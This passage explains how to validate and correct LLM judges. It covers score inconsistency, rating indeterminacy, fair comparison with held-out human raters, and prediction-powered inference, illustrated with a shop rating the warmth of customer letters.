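Measuring how much a judge's scores vary is still worthwhile. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents inconsistent scores across several kinds of generated text, and Girrbach and colleagues found that even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but the result moves toward the judge's usual answer, which may differ from the customers'.

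Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured judges' consistency and their agreement with human raters on the same answers. Two small open models each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, and LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average. The human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, so disagreement among them does not explain these results. Both judges were weak, the model they scored was very weak, and only a fifth of the questions were about writing, so the correlations are weak evidence about current judges of style.

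The same pattern appears with a stronger judge in *MEDit-Bench* (2026), where Gemini 3 Pro compared edited videos. It repeated its verdict 83% to 87% of the time when the videos stayed in the same order, but swapping them changed the win rates greatly.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

To validate a judge, researchers usually collect several human ratings for each text, take the majority or median as the right answer, and count how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge.

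Take the line "we are watching it like anxious parents" and the question "Is this sarcastic?" Under *forced choice*, each rater must answer yes or no. Under *response-set elicitation*, each rater marks every answer they find reasonable. Suppose ten customers have these views:

| Reasonable answers | Customers | Answer when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Only yes | 4 | Yes |
| Only no | 3 | No |
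| Both | 3 | No |

When forced to choose whether the line is sarcastic, six of the ten customers say no and four say yes, so the official answer is no. Yet seven of the ten think the line could reasonably be sarcastic. If the shop wants to hold back any letter that at least half of its customers might take as sarcastic, it should hold this one back. Validation against the official answer will therefore pass a judge that answers no and lets the letter through, and fail one that answers yes and correctly holds it back.

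For each answer, the shop could instead compare the share of customers who accept it with the share of the judge's repeated runs that accept it. 0.7 of customers accept "yes" and 0.6 accept "no". If a judge accepts "yes" in 0.8 of its runs and "no" in 0.5, its squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A judge that always accepts "no" and never accepts "yes" has an error of 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, fluency and toxicity. They asked LLM judges for both kinds of answer. When forced to choose, the judges differed widely in how they resolved ambiguous cases. In one fluency task, judges that chose the negative answer also found the positive one reasonable 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the judge. According to the final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, validation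 by forced choice picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets.

That figure comes partly from a simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on the judges' behaviour, and the usual method did worse as the assumed ambiguity grew. Nobody yet knows the right value for questions about warmth or humour.

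Their advice takes little work to follow. Where possible, the shop should add a third option and say exactly when to use it, for example "choose *maybe* if a customer could reasonably read it either way". If it already has a large set of forced choices, it can collect answers both with and without the third option on a small subset, and use those to estimate the rest. In the simulations, about 100 of these double ratings did almost as well as complete response sets.

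### Comparing the judge with a person

A judge's rate of agreement with the majority means little without a human rate to compare it with. For example, a judge that matches the majority on only 70% of letters could still do better than a customer, who might match it on 65%. The human rate is also easy to calculate unfairly.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found two sources of unfairness in software engineering tests of LLM judges. The tests covered summaries of code, commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change) and the readability of code. Three to nine people had rated each item.

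Researchers often compare the judge's ratings with the median human rating, but compare people's ratings with one another. The median is easier to match because it smooths out individual quirks. When six raters scored how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, they disagreed by at least two points on half of the messages. On those messages, GPT-4 seemed much better than a person because its agreement with the median was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40.

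He and colleagues then measured the human raters against the same kind of target, comparing each rater's scores with the median of the other five. The raters reached 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead could be due to chance.

The other source of unfairness is the choice of contested items. Suppose three customers rate a letter 1, 3 and 5 for warmth. The median is 3, so an outsider who gives every letter a 3 matches it without reading anything. But the customer who gave 1 is compared with the other two customers' median of 4, and the one who gave 5 with a median of 2, so each misses by three points. The letter counts as contested because these customers disagreed, which guarantees that they will score poorly on it as a group, while the outsider's ratings played no part in its selection.

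When He and colleagues measured how well code summaries covered the code, GPT-4-turbo still led the held-out raters by 0.43 on the most contested summaries. To test whether the lead came from how the summaries were selected, they put a person in the judge's place and selected summaries using only the other two raters' disagreement. The person led by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. A lead on contested items is therefore not evidence that a model judges them better than people do.

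Over all items, people beat the best original judge on all three tests, although the gap on readability could be due to chance. Newer models brought no consistent gain. He and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several judging steps or agents to produce a score. None of the five beat the original judge in more than four of nine comparisons. In judging how well summaries covered Java code, a held-out person reached 0.84, GPT-4-turbo 0.58, Opus 4.8 0.59 and GPT-5.5 0.52. The three newer models used prompts that earlier researchers had picked for older judges, so different prompts might have raised their scores.

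The reasoning about fair comparisons also applies to stories and letters, because it doesn't depend on what people are rating. But the gap between people and models may be a different size. Readers often agree less about fiction than programmers do about a commit message, which would lower the held-out person's score and make that score easier for a model judge to match.

LitBench can't be used to compare a judge with an individual reader, because it records vote totals and not individual readers' choices. If a typical reader would pick the more popular story 65% of the time, a judge that picks it 73% of the time predicts the crowd better than that reader does. This wouldn't show that the judge has better taste, because the reader wasn't trying to predict the crowd.

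The majority is also a poor target when readers barely agree, a problem that *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* raises about stories. If 55% of all readers prefer one story to another, a panel of three will favour it 57% of the time, and two such panels will pick the same winner only 51% of the time. A judge that always picked the more popular story would still appear wrong on 43% of such pairs.

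He and colleagues also propose a single score, *human-ceiling agreement*, on which random rating scores 0 and an average person scores 1. It measures how far the judge's ratings are from each person's, and gives more weight to items on which people agree. Suppose three customers rate one letter 5, 5 and 5, another 4, 4 and 3, and a third 1, 3 and 5. If each rating from 1 to 5 is equally common overall, the letters' weights are 2, 0.67 and 0. A judge that rates the first two letters 4 scores 0.60, whatever it gives the third.

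Ignoring the third letter makes sense if the question confused the customers. But if the letter contains a joke that one customer loved and another hated, the score leaves out the letter on which taste mattered most. The shop should report such letters separately and keep asking people about them, as He and colleagues recommend for contested items. The comparison with a held-out person requires at least four customers per letter, or six if one group selects the contested letters and another judges them.

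### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A judge can be biased and still useful if the shop measures the bias and subtracts it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the general method, *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a few human labels with many from a model. To find out how often customers would call the new model's letter warmer than the old one's, the shop would:

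1. collect 2,200 pairs of letters about the same delivery problems;
2. choose 200 pairs at random and show each to a different customer;
3. have the judge compare all 2,200 pairs, using both orders;
4. measure the judge's error on the 200 pairs and subtract it from the judge's result on the other 2,000.

Suppose nobody answers "equally warm", and the 200 pairs come out like this:

| | Customer picks new letter | Customer picks old letter | Total |
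|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks new letter | 96 | 44 | 140 |
| Judge picks old letter | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

The judge picked the new letter in 70% of these pairs and customers picked it in 58%, so the judge favours the new model by 12 points. On the other 2,000 pairs, the judge picked the new letter 72% of the time. The corrected estimate is:

72% + (58% − 70%) = 60%

The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the correction. For each of the 200 pairs, subtract the judge's choice from the customer's, counting the new letter as 1 and the old one as 0. The result is −1 for 44 pairs, +1 for 20 and 0 for the rest, and its variance is 0.306. The variance of the judge's choices on the other 2,000 pairs is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202. The 95% margin is therefore:

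1.96 × √(0.306 / 200 + 0.202 / 2,000) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points

The 200 customers alone would have given an estimate of 58%, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. The correction removed the judge's bias, but the 2,000 extra verdicts made the estimate less precise because the judge agreed with customers on only 68% of pairs, slightly more than the judges in *DSArena* did. In this example, the simple correction is more precise than the human sample alone only if the judge agrees with customers on more than about three-quarters of pairs. With 90% agreement, the margin would fall to about 4.8 points, the same as from asking about 400 customers.

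A less accurate judge can still help a little if the shop gives it less weight. The estimate is then the customers' 58% plus only part of the two-point difference between the judge's results on the two sets. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate is 58% + 0.3 × 2% = 58.6%, with a margin of 6.5 points.

The method corrects an average but leaves individual verdicts unchanged. It can't use the 44 letters in the sample to identify which of the other 2,000 the judge got wrong, so a developer who trains a model on the judge's choices will still train on its mistakes. The method also takes the human answers as they are. Guerdan and colleagues warn that if forced choice distorts those answers, the correction will be distorted too. Customers should therefore be able to answer "equally warm", which the shop can count as half a win.

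If the shop uses single scores instead of comparisons, it needs human scores for both models' letters, because the judge may overrate one model more than the other. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests corrections under an extreme version of this problem, in which a different judge scores each group.

The shop also needs a new human sample whenever it changes the judge, even for an upgrade. In *RankJudge* (2026), a test on conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was substantially less accurate than Opus 4.6, and four revised prompts did not close the gap.
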